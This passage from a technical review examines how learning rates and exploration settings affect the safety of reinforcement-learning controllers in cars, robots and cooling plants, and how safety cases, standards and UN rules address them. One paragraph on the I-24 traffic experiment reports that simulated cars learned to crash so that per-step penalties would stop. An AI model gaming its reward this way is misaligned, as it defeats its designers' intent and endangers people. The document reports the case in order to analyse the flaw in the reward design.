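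The safety proof for the backup controller requires it to take over at a point from which it can provably recover. With the published settings, the proof doesn't cover the physical robot. On a scale where 1 is the safety limit, the backup takes over at 0.6 and aims for 0.18, but the proof covers only a region extending 0.3 from that target, up to 0.48. Elsewhere, the paper gives the takeover point as 0.3. That is inside the region, but a different condition, on the error in the physical model, would then fail. One of the numbers may be a misprint.

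The evidence from the robot consists of plots and videos of individual runs and does not include a failure rate over repeated training. A robot that falls over at walking speed is also much less dangerous than a car that leaves its lane.

### A policy tested in real traffic

In the Honda trial by Isele and colleagues, a full-sized car had to turn left across traffic at an ordinary T-junction in Mountain View, California. The policy was trained entirely in a simulator before it controlled the car, which detected other vehicles with six laser scanners and three radars.

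The policy could wait or pull away at one of three accelerations, up to 1.5 metres per second squared. The filter treated every other vehicle as moving at a constant speed, with a margin of error that grew with time. Isele and colleagues trained each policy on 20,000 simulated turns. One version learned to make other cars brake as little as possible, and another to keep as far from them as possible. They report no collisions during training with either version, although the car came within 4 metres of another vehicle.

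The guarantee depends heavily on how other drivers react. In one example, another car's position has a typical error of 5 metres, which combines 4 metres from the driver's choices with 3 metres from random noise. The filter leaves a margin of 15 metres, and the other driver helps by moving 8 metres out of the way. The noise would then have to exceed 23 metres to use up the margin, and the probability of that is at most about 0.9%. If the driver moves 8 metres the wrong way instead, only 7 metres remain and the bound rises to about 9%. With five such cars, the bound is about 4% if the drivers all move out of the way and 46% if they all move the wrong way. The true risks may be far lower, but a guarantee this loose can't establish that the car is safe enough for public roads.

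The trial tested a policy that explored in simulation and then ran behind a filter. The car didn't learn in real traffic, so the trial can't show how a car should explore there.

### Why small trials can't settle the settings

Low speed makes exploration much safer. In a small car with 1.7 metres between its axles, a steering error of 1 degree at 10 kilometres an hour moves the car about 4 centimetres sideways in the first second. At 100 kilometres an hour, the same error moves it about 4 metres, enough to put it in the next lane, so noise that was only uncomfortable in the Twizy could be fatal on a motorway.

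A human ready to intervene is also less useful at higher speeds, because the car travels further before they react. In a one-second reaction time, it covers 2.8 metres at 10 kilometres an hour and 28 metres at 100. The number of interventions also depends on the driver's habits, not only on how well the policy drives, since a driver who takes over early makes a policy look worse than one who waits.

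Private roads and test layouts exclude most of the situations that make driving dangerous. In the trials where learning took place on the physical vehicle, the hazards were mainly lane edges, fixed obstacles and loss of balance. The vehicles didn't have to learn how pedestrians or other drivers respond to an unusual manoeuvre. A policy could handle every test layout without having encountered a child running into the road.

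The small number of training runs is another weakness. If a learning rate makes one run in five fail, three runs will still all succeed 51% of the time. In the simulated drifting experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, even eight runs per learning rate left considerable doubt about which rate was more reliable. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a trial in which the vehicle failed to learn.

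None of these trials compared several learning rates or noise levels on the same physical vehicle. The racing car used a learning rate ten times that of the walking robot, but the machines, tasks and safeguards were all different. A successful trial shows only that its settings worked with its safeguards, not that a lower rate would have been safer or a higher one dangerous.

The racing car would be well suited to testing this. Twenty training runs at each of two learning rates would take about 14 hours of driving, plus time for charging and testing. If 5 runs failed at one rate and 15 at the other, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Researchers could count how often the car left the track both during and after training, and repeat the comparison with different amounts of exploration. The results wouldn't apply directly to a road car, but they would show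 how the settings affect safety on a real machine.

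## Deployed systems and the incident record

Trials with a single vehicle can't show how a learned policy performs across a fleet or over months of use. Two published deployments provide better evidence. In a traffic experiment, 100 cars ran a frozen policy, while a system that cooled two buildings kept exploring and retrained every day. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, discloses less about its training. Crash reports are also unlikely to reveal whether a badly chosen learning rate contributed to a crash.

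### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

Dense traffic often forms stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and cars far behind stop. A car that keeps a larger gap and a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe a test of this idea with 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. Each car had a human driver, and the policy influenced only speed and following distance.

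All the trial and error took place in a simulator. A lead car replayed speeds recorded on the same highway, and the learner followed it with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The first version of the reward subtracted points for fuel use and acceleration at every step and never added any. The simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the deductions. If each step deducts 0.5 points and 100 steps remain, crashing avoids a 50-point loss. A lower learning rate would only have delayed this. The crashes continued after the reward was changed to add a point per step and penalize bad gaps. They ended with the third version, which also counted the fuel burned by the cars behind and looked further ahead.

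On the road, the policy chose two settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, a maximum speed and one of three following distances (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It had no direct control of the brakes or accelerator. A rule first limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, then to between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, the policy could therefore choose any setting from 35 to 55 mph. Below 15 mph, the limits always produced a setting of 20 mph, so the policy's speed output had no effect.

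The engineers exported the trained network to the cars in ONNX, a standard file format for running such networks, so the policy was frozen. They list changes to the surrounding software from one day to the next, but no retraining.

| Day | Cars using the learned policy | Problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Slow response from the cruise control, missing data from the traffic server, unreliable direction check, speed setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
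| Tuesday | 8 (bad weather kept the main fleet off the road) | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80 | Some eastbound locations identified as westbound, server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 | None |

Most of these faults clearly lay outside the network. The published speed limits also rule out the network as the source of the 59 mph setting at a standstill.

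In a simulation of congested traffic with 4% automated cars, the policy raised fuel economy by 9.1%. The road test produced no comparable figure, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have flowed without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car. Speeds and accelerations varied less among the vehicles closer to it, with a spread, by their measure, of 10.2 within 300 metres and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

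Vehicles close behind an automated car also burned less fuel per second, but they drove more slowly on average, so they may not have saved any fuel per mile. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They compared speed, acceleration and fuel use but not collisions, so the results don't show whether the policy made driving safer.

### Exploration in a working cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month trials of a system called BCOOLER on chiller plants, which supply cold water for cooling large buildings. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran the trials, one at a university and the other at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to minimise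 energy use. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so BCOOLER learned from each plant's own data and retrained every day.

At each decision, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on quantities subject to 24 other limits. BCOOLER discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks broke a limit. For example, if water had to stay at or below 45°F, a combination with an average predicted maximum of 44.2°F would pass with a standard deviation of 0.5°F but fail with one of 1°F.

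BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, and only among the combinations that had passed. For example, one combination might have a predicted power use of 500 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 5, and another 510 with a standard deviation of 30. In a normal decision, BCOOLER added the standard deviation to the prediction, giving 505 and 540, and chose the first combination. When exploring, it subtracted the standard deviation, giving 495 and 480, and chose at random with a preference for lower values.

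It is unclear how strong that preference is, so an exploration rate of 5% can describe two very different amounts of randomness. The published formula multiplies each score by a setting of 0.01, which would make the second combination only 1.16 times as likely as the first in this example. But Luo and colleagues call the setting a temperature, and a temperature normally divides the score. If it does here, BCOOLER would practically always choose the second combination.

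The networks needed varied data. The plant's rule-based controller had rarely changed some settings, so networks trained on its records predicted energy use from the weather and the building's demand without using those settings. Choosing the inputs more carefully helped, but the networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The engineers solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Some of the variety came from BCOOLER's normal decisions, so the result doesn't show that 5% was the right exploration rate. The engineers also used a learning rate of 0.001 but report no comparison with other values, because each would have needed a long trial.

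The faults mostly came from limits and sensors. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted combination, so control returned to the rule-based controller. Control also returned to it if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and an operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on.

Sensors also drifted. One chiller's sensor read 2°F too high, and BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. That saved energy, but if someone had recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F over the limit. BCOOLER might have been slow to correct this because it retrained on all its past data, and after 60 days, one new day makes up less than 2% of the total.

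BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less at the other site. The two controllers alternated by day, and the analysis compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The developers measured these savings themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, an outside assessment, accepts BCOOLER as a case of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't accept Google's earlier data-centre cooling as a confirmed case because that system may have used predictive control. The distinction is small, since BCOOLER also relies on predictions, looking only 15 minutes ahead and usually choosing the option with the best predicted result.

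### Why the plant could afford to explore

A cooling plant responds slowly, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Suppose a building needs 2,800 kilowatts of cooling and an exploratory setting provides 10% too little for five minutes. The shortfall leaves 84 megajoules of extra heat. If the plant's pipes hold 100 cubic metres of water, that heat warms the water by 0.2°C. By contrast, a car at motorway speed can leave its lane within about a second of a small steering error.

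The plant also explores far less often than a car would. With a decision every five minutes, an exploration rate of 5% gives about 14 exploratory actions a day, or roughly 650 in a three-month trial in which BCOOLER runs every other day. At the same rate, a car that makes ten decisions a second would take 650 exploratory actions in 22 minutes.

The rule-based controller could take over at almost any moment without creating a new danger, whereas a car in a motorway lane can't always stop safely.

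Exploration can cause lasting damage even in slow systems. Switching chillers on and off too often wears them out, so the engineers allowed a change only every two hours and left the number of running chillers to fixed rules. They also kept BCOOLER from choosing the order in which the chillers ran, because the effects of that choice take weeks to appear.

### What developers of driving systems disclose

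Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a separate model called the Critic evaluates the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving by cars on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the improved policy in simulation, and releases it only after a safety review. The post refers to "continuous learning", but this process implies that the fleet improves from release to release and no car changes its own policy while driving. Waymo doesn't state this outright.

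The post doesn't give a learning rate or an exploration setting. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the cars run smaller models trained to reproduce the behaviour of the large models that Waymo trains first. This process, called distillation, has its own learning rate, and a setting that worked well for the large model could still lead to a poor copy.

Each Waymo car has a separate layer, which the company calls a "hard backstop", that checks every planned path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check paths against physical limits and traffic laws. If reinforcement learning shaped the layer, its reliability also depends on how well the developers chose its training settings, which would not be true of a check based only on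 fixed rules.

Waymo also claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. The company's figure covers the whole system, including sensors, maps and the checking layer, so it can't show whether the training settings were cautious. Waymo has a commercial interest in its account. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's argument that competitors take risks by relying on a single end-to-end model.

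Research papers give more detail. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia driving model that explains its decisions in words, with reinforcement learning as the last of three training stages. *VeriFine* (2026) further trained a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for 2,700 updates. The optimizer it used typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update, which would limit the total change to about 0.027. The rate is a hundredth of BCOOLER's, but the model could already drive and only needed adjusting.

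*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) starts from cases in which a human driver took over from the automated system. The reinforcement learning takes place in two-second reconstructions of those scenes, not on real roads. A penalty keeps the policy close to its initial version so that excessive exploration doesn't make it worse.

Both *VeriFine* and *Learning from Mistakes* use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy proposes several actions for the same scene, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the action's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four manoeuvres receive a reward of 0.9 and the fourth receives 0.2 because it nearly causes a crash. The fourth scores −1.73. It would also score −1.73 if it had received 0.89 because it was slightly uncomfortable. The algorithm therefore discourages both equally,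 and lowering the learning rate weakens both corrections equally. If all four manoeuvres were identical, the algorithm would learn nothing from the scene, so GRPO needs some exploration even when it starts from a good policy.

### What a crash report can reveal

None of these accounts attributes harm from a deployed system to a learning rate or an exploration setting. That is weak evidence that these settings have never caused harm, because most of the accounts come from developers and a crash report would rarely identify either setting as a cause.

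Crash reports describe a car's behaviour, such as its speed and braking, and different faults could produce the same behaviour. If a driverless car brakes too late and hits a cyclist, for example, its sensors may have missed the cyclist, or the reward may have put too little weight on keeping a distance. The policy may also have explored late braking too rarely to learn its consequences, or a high learning rate may have left it unstable when training stopped.

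Public statements after an incident may not help either. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published its 2025 description of its models after deadly incidents involving pets. The description doesn't discuss those incidents or how training might have contributed to them.

Crash statistics could in principle show that one release was worse than another, but serious crashes may be too rare for a reliable comparison. Suppose they occur once every 10 million miles on average, and a release drives 20 million miles before it is replaced. The expected number of serious crashes is two. A bad setting that doubled the risk would raise it to four, but about 14% of normal releases would have four or more by chance. Even a clear difference wouldn't identify the cause, because a new release usually changes many things at once.

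To test whether the learning rate caused a crash, an investigator would have to train new policies at the original rate and at a lower one, with several seeds each, and run them through a reconstruction of the crash. If eight of ten policies trained at the original rate crashed and only one of ten trained at the lower rate did, the learning rate would be a likely cause. Usually only the developer has the data and computing power for this test, and the result would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the scene.

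Harm from exploration during live operation would be easier to trace than harm from a bad policy update. BCOOLER decided at random whether to explore, so its software could log each exploratory action, and an engineer could check whether one came just before a fault. To trace a bad update, the engineer would also need a saved copy of each day's policy.

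## Safety cases and acceptance tests for tuned policies

Developers can rarely identify a badly chosen learning rate from crash reports, so they have to look for its effects before release. Safety engineers organise this work around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main methods for building a safety case for a learned component require developers to justify their chosen learning rate and amount of exploration, and to show that the resulting policy is safe enough. They don't set upper limits on either setting. Developers can record the justification in a few lines of a log, but they may need millions of trials to produce the evidence that the policy is safe.

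### What developers must record about tuning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, the developer fills in a template for part of the safety argument. The template is a tree with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. If a stage fails, the developer returns to an earlier one.

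At the model-learning stage, developers must keep a log that will "document and justify all key decisions" made during learning, and Hawkins and colleagues give hyperparameter changes as an example. The template also includes a claim that the developer has tuned the model's parameters appropriately for the safety requirements. This wording is loose, since training sets the parameters and developers tune the hyperparameters. The evidence for this claim is the log, which is the developers' own account of what they did. Test results support a separate claim that the model meets its safety requirements.

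In a log entry, "because it is the default" is a poor justification for a learning rate of 0.0003. For the simulated drifting car of Hoshino and colleagues, a useful entry would list the four rates they tried, report that six of eight runs collapsed at the lowest, and give the number that collapsed at the rate they chose. The guidance on model learning requires developers to explain how their choices affect performance and robustness. It doesn't explicitly require them to log failed runs, but they can hardly explain the effect of a learning rate without counting the failures.

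Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply the method to a camera system that detects stop signs. Their list of choices to log includes learning-rate schedulers, which change the rate during training. The log should give the reason for each choice and the improvement that followed. Developers who combine techniques in a new way must also show that the combination works as well as expected, which is sensible because settings can interact. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers choose settings partly for reasons other than safety, as long as the choice doesn't compromise the safety requirements. A developer could therefore use a high learning rate just to save computing time if the final model passed its tests.

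AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), also from York, adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

### Where the settings enter AMLAS-RL

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages of AMLAS. During scoping, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the policy has to meet. These requirements don't depend on the technology, so the learning-rate and exploration settings don't matter yet.

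In the requirements stage, engineers restate the safety requirements in a form that suits reinforcement learning and flag any that conflict with the policy's goal. For example, a vehicle that has to arrive quickly may gain by cutting through a dangerous area. The developers must then choose between a fixed penalty in the reward and a separate constraint cost. If they choose a constraint cost with an adjustable penalty, they add another learning rate, for the Lagrange multiplier.

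Exploration enters at the data stage, which produces data sets in supervised learning. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so the engineers instead write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. Imrie and colleagues treat the simulator as a source of data, which has to match the real machine and cover the conditions it will meet. They want the training plan to encourage exploration rather than limit it, and to return the learner to earlier situations where appropriate.

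That is reasonable in a simulator. They apply the same data criteria to further training on the physical machine, but don't add a limit on exploration there. A developer would have to derive one from the safety requirements, which also apply during training if it takes place on the machine.

The learning rate belongs in the development log of the model-learning stage, although Imrie and colleagues don't name it. They mention the network design, the software and above all the reward function. They also point out that the reward function influences which situations the learner explores, so a decision in this stage affects the data requirements of the previous one. The learning rate has the same effect, because a policy that changes quickly soon stops visiting the situations that earlier versions visited. A developer who changes the rate may therefore have to revise the training plan too.

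A separate team, which doesn't need to know the learning rate, verifies the policy using a test plan that the developers haven't seen. The last stage tests the policy inside the complete system and records faulty behaviour. A single action may look harmless, so the record has to cover sequences of actions. This stage should also reveal any exploration noise that someone forgot to switch off.

### A delivery vehicle that passed its first tests

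Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It receives 48 sensor readings and sets the speeds of its left and right wheels. The goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones are in random positions. The vehicle has to reach the goal before its energy runs out after 250 steps, and must do so on at least 60% of missions. It may spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. (A real vehicle would need far stricter limits.)

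The training plan initially specified 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each, twice as long as the energy would last, to give the vehicle more time to explore. The developers used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that normally explores by adding noise to its commands. They justify the choice of algorithm but give neither the learning rate nor the amount of noise, and refer readers to a code repository for details of the networks. So the demonstration doesn't show how to justify either setting adequately.

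The reward increased as the vehicle moved closer to the goal. Each step in an unsafe zone was meant to subtract 0.1 points and a collision 10, so 100 unsafe steps carried the same penalty as one collision. The reward does not change at the 20-step limit. The printed formula subtracts negative values for the penalties, which would turn them into bonuses. This is presumably a misprint, but in a real development log, such a mistake could mislead anyone who later retrained the policy.

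The developers ran 1,000 internal tests, and the policy met all three requirements. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 targeted trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They used 5,000 further trials to estimate the probabilities in a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used a program to calculate the chance of each outcome from that model.

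| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from simplified model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

In the targeted trials, the policy did not meet the requirements for reaching the goal and for unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the data stage and reconsider all three plans. The developers could start more training episodes close to the obstacle, which would give the vehicle experience there without adding noise to its commands elsewhere. The verification team would then need a new test, because the policy would have been trained for this one.

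The passes are also uncertain. The vehicle succeeded in 304 of the 500 general trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65.1% for its true success rate. The true rate may therefore be below the required 60%. The interval for the targeted trials is about 51.5% to 63.7%, so those trials don't establish a failure on this requirement either.

The vehicle would have to succeed in about 64% of 500 trials to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate exceeds 60%. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this, the team would need about 15,000 trials if the true rate were 61%, but only about 580 if it were 65%. A developer who tunes the policy to exceed the requirement by a clear margin can therefore run far fewer trials.

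The collision result is convincing in the general trials, where the interval is about 3% to 7%. In the targeted trials, the interval is about 4% to 11%, so the collision rate near the obstacle could exceed the limit.

The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results are averages over missions. If the agent spent 10 steps in unsafe zones on four missions in five and 40 on the fifth, the average would be 16, which would look like a pass even though one mission in five broke the limit. A developer who used this average to choose between learning rates could pick the one with more violations.

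### Judging a retuned policy from old drives

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a test that a developer can apply before running a retuned policy, to check whether it is at least as good as the one already in use. The algorithm divides recorded drives into two sets, and uses one to find a promising new policy and the other to calculate a cautious lower estimate of that policy's average reward. It proposes the new policy only if this estimate exceeds a minimum that the developer chose, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The developer also chooses the permitted probability of wrongly accepting a policy, such as 5%.

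The test doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the new policy. A bad learning rate would produce a poor candidate, and the test would usually reject it. This approach comes closest to making the learning rate irrelevant to safety, but only for policies trained without acting on the road.

However, the test depends on past exploration. It estimates the new policy's reward by giving extra weight to recorded drives in which the old policy acted as the new one would. Suppose each drive has 100 decisions, with three possible commands at each, and the new policy takes no random actions and departs from the old policy's preferred command only once per drive. If the old policy used an epsilon of 0.1, only about one recorded drive in 28,000 matches the new policy throughout. With an epsilon of 0.015, about one in 540 does, because the old policy takes fewer random actions in the other 99 decisions.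 With an epsilon of zero, no drive matches, so the records contain no evidence about the change.

More refined calculations also use partial matches and need fewer drives. But a developer who switches off all exploration in a working system can't test its successor this way, and a lot of exploration also makes the test less informative. The test covers only the average reward, so it can't rule out occasional crashes.

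### Trials without a failure

The simplest acceptance test for rare crashes is to count trials without one. If each trial independently has probability p of a crash, the chance of completing n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n trials without a crash, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate per trial is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

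To show that fewer than one trial in a million fails, a developer needs 3 million trials without a failure. If one fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million, and the developer should decide in advance whether to allow for a failure. A policy also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of one in 2 million, it would complete 3 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time, compared with 74% at a rate of one in 10 million.

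Retuning a policy resets its trial count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Repeated retuning also makes a lucky pass more likely. A policy with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer retunes after each failed test and tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can prevent this increase by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and requiring more trials for each.

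If each trial lasts a minute, 3 million trials take 50,000 hours, which 1,000 simulators running at normal speed can complete in about two days. But the trials have to differ. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, running 10,000 scenarios 300 times each provides no more evidence than running them once, and supports only a limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The developers also can't reuse scenarios from training or tuning. Even then, the trials only measure the failure rate in simulation, and the developers need separate evidence that the simulator matches real driving.

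### Testing the policy and testing the training procedure

These trials test one frozen policy, which may have come from a lucky training run. That matters if the developer plans to retrain the policy every month with the same settings, because each run will produce a different policy, but not if the developer releases exactly the policy that was tested.

To show that the settings reliably produce acceptable policies, the developer has to repeat the training with several seeds. Five successful runs out of five are weak evidence, since up to 45% of runs could still fail (at 95% confidence). Ten successes out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and 59 out of 59 lower it to 5%. Few developers can afford to train a large policy 59 times, so testing every new policy thoroughly is usually more practical than relying on its settings. Paterson and colleagues also treat each trained model as distinct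 because training is partly random, and they repeat the deployment stage whenever an updated model goes into use.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the harm from a bad policy by releasing it to a few vehicles first. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, and a new policy causes a dangerous event once every 1,000 hours. If all the cars receive it at once, about ten events will occur on the first day. If only ten cars receive it, the first event will take about ten days on average, and the developer can withdraw the policy before the other 990 cars use it.

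Staging is much less effective against rare faults. By the rule of three, ten cars would need about 82 years without an event to show that the rate is below one per million hours, and the whole fleet would need 300 days. The early stages can therefore catch gross mistakes, such as a policy made unstable by a high learning rate, but not a slightly higher risk of a fatal crash.

Withdrawing a policy also requires a safe alternative. For a frozen policy, this is usually the previous version, if it still works with the rest of the software. For a policy that learns online, the developer also has to restore the critic and the optimizer's stored averages. If the faulty critic remains, the next updates may push the restored policy back towards the same mistake. Paterson and colleagues want developers to check the component against its safety requirements during use and provide a way to recover,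 such as switching to another component. They also want developers to revisit the requirements when the surroundings change.

### Published safety cases for reinforcement learning

Few complete safety cases for reinforcement learning are public. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page on *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three applications of the method: detecting wildfires from satellites, emergency braking for pedestrians, and treating sepsis. Only the sepsis system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Paterson and colleagues report that setting the scope of the safety case and defining the safety requirements was a significant challenge. Clinicians, safety engineers and developers had to work out together what counts as unsafe treatment and how the system's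 recommendations could contribute to it. They turned the results into specific requirements and constraints, including some on model learning.

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) gives the published example closest to driving. Its safety case covers a learned component that takes a Quanser QCar, a small research car, through a four-way junction with three other cars. The safety case starts with a hazard analysis and then applies the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment. It omits the stages for data, model learning and verification, so it doesn't include the development log in which a developer would justify the learning rate and exploration settings.

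Imrie and colleagues note that the QCar case was added to an existing component, whereas they want developers to build the argument during development. Someone who writes the safety case after tuning can still test the finished policy, but may not be able to find out how many learning rates the developers tried or how many runs failed.

Few examples are available, partly because of secrecy and the work involved, so developers have little to compare their own justifications with. Sivakumar notes that a published safety case can reveal sensitive details of a system to competitors or attackers, and that the project behind the pedestrian braking system took about two years. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes another framework, SAFE-RL, and demonstrates it on three applications for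 small drones.

### When the policy keeps learning

A conventional safety case relies on predictions of how a system will behave, which may stop being true if the system learns while in use. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) therefore base their argument on how the system changes. They split the claim that the system is acceptably safe into four parts: its current configuration is safe, it can change to a new one safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state if it can't, and that state is itself safe. They don't work out what evidence would support each part.

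Every new policy is a new configuration for a car that learns online. Hildisch and colleagues' racing car loaded a new policy every second, so a half-hour run would need evidence for about 1,800 changes. A lower learning rate would make each parameter change smaller, but even a small change can reverse a steering command, so the evidence has to concern the car's behaviour, not just the size of the parameter changes.

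Bragg and Habli argue that excessive safety constraints may make a system less safe, because a learner that can never do anything wrong may not find out what is safe. They suggest letting the system learn in a simulator, where it can't hurt anyone, but acknowledge that the simulator may differ from the real world. The first question they leave open is how far developers should constrain learning.

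AMLAS does not make it easier to assure a policy that keeps changing after release. If developers have to repeat the deployment checks for every update, they can do so for a monthly release but not for a policy that changes every second. This favours freezing the policy at release. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend AMLAS to provide continuous assurance.

Until then, a developer who wants online learning could try to show that the car stays safe whatever the policy does within fixed limits. The safety case would then depend on those limits and not on the learning rate or exploration noise. The racing car had such limits on its steering and speed adjustments but could still leave the track, so a road car would need tighter ones. Tighter limits would also give the policy less to learn.

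## Standards and laws on training choices and learning after release

The main standards and laws for road vehicles set no maximum learning rate or exploration rate. The standards mostly require developers to justify how they built a system, and a developer can justify a learning rate in a safety case. The laws apply to the released software and to later changes in it, so a retrained policy has to satisfy them too. A rule that requires approval for every new version largely prevents a car from learning while it drives, even if the rule doesn't mention learning.

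### Standards for road vehicles

Developers usually refer to four standards. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a software fault that applies the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, and developers have to search for the conditions that trigger them. For instance, a policy may take a wet bend too fast because it had little training on wet bends. A policy with too little exploration near the edge of the lane is another typical example.

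ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both ideas to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must review after three years. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, not on the details of particular methods. The August 2024 draft had a chapter on choosing AI technologies and development measures that listed documents for the developer to produce. A justification of the learning rate would fit in those documents.

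UL 4600 consists mostly of long lists of topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover. It comes closest to addressing online learning, because it requires the safety case to show that later changes in learned behaviour don't compromise safety. This allows online learning in principle, but the developer needs evidence about policies that don't yet exist.

| Standard | Edition | Access | Training settings | Learning after release |
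|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Paid | No specific rules | Impact analysis for any change |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Paid | General guidance on machine learning | Monitoring for new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Paid (227 Swiss francs) | Justified choice of development measures | Measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Free to read online | Part of the safety case | Safety case covers changes in learned behaviour |

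### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts: UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

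Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it on that date.

The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Japan's representative explained this in a meeting record attached to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. An auditor would therefore consider a learning rate, if at all, when examining how the manufacturer developed the system.

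Auditors have little guidance for judging whether a developer's justification for a learning rate of, say, 0.0003 is good enough, and the UN has not yet agreed any. A 2025 proposal, UNECE's *AI*, noted that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing the development of AI. The UNECE forum then set up a working group, whose April 2026 draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists risks at five stages of an AI system's life, including model design and training. The group plans to submit a formal version in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

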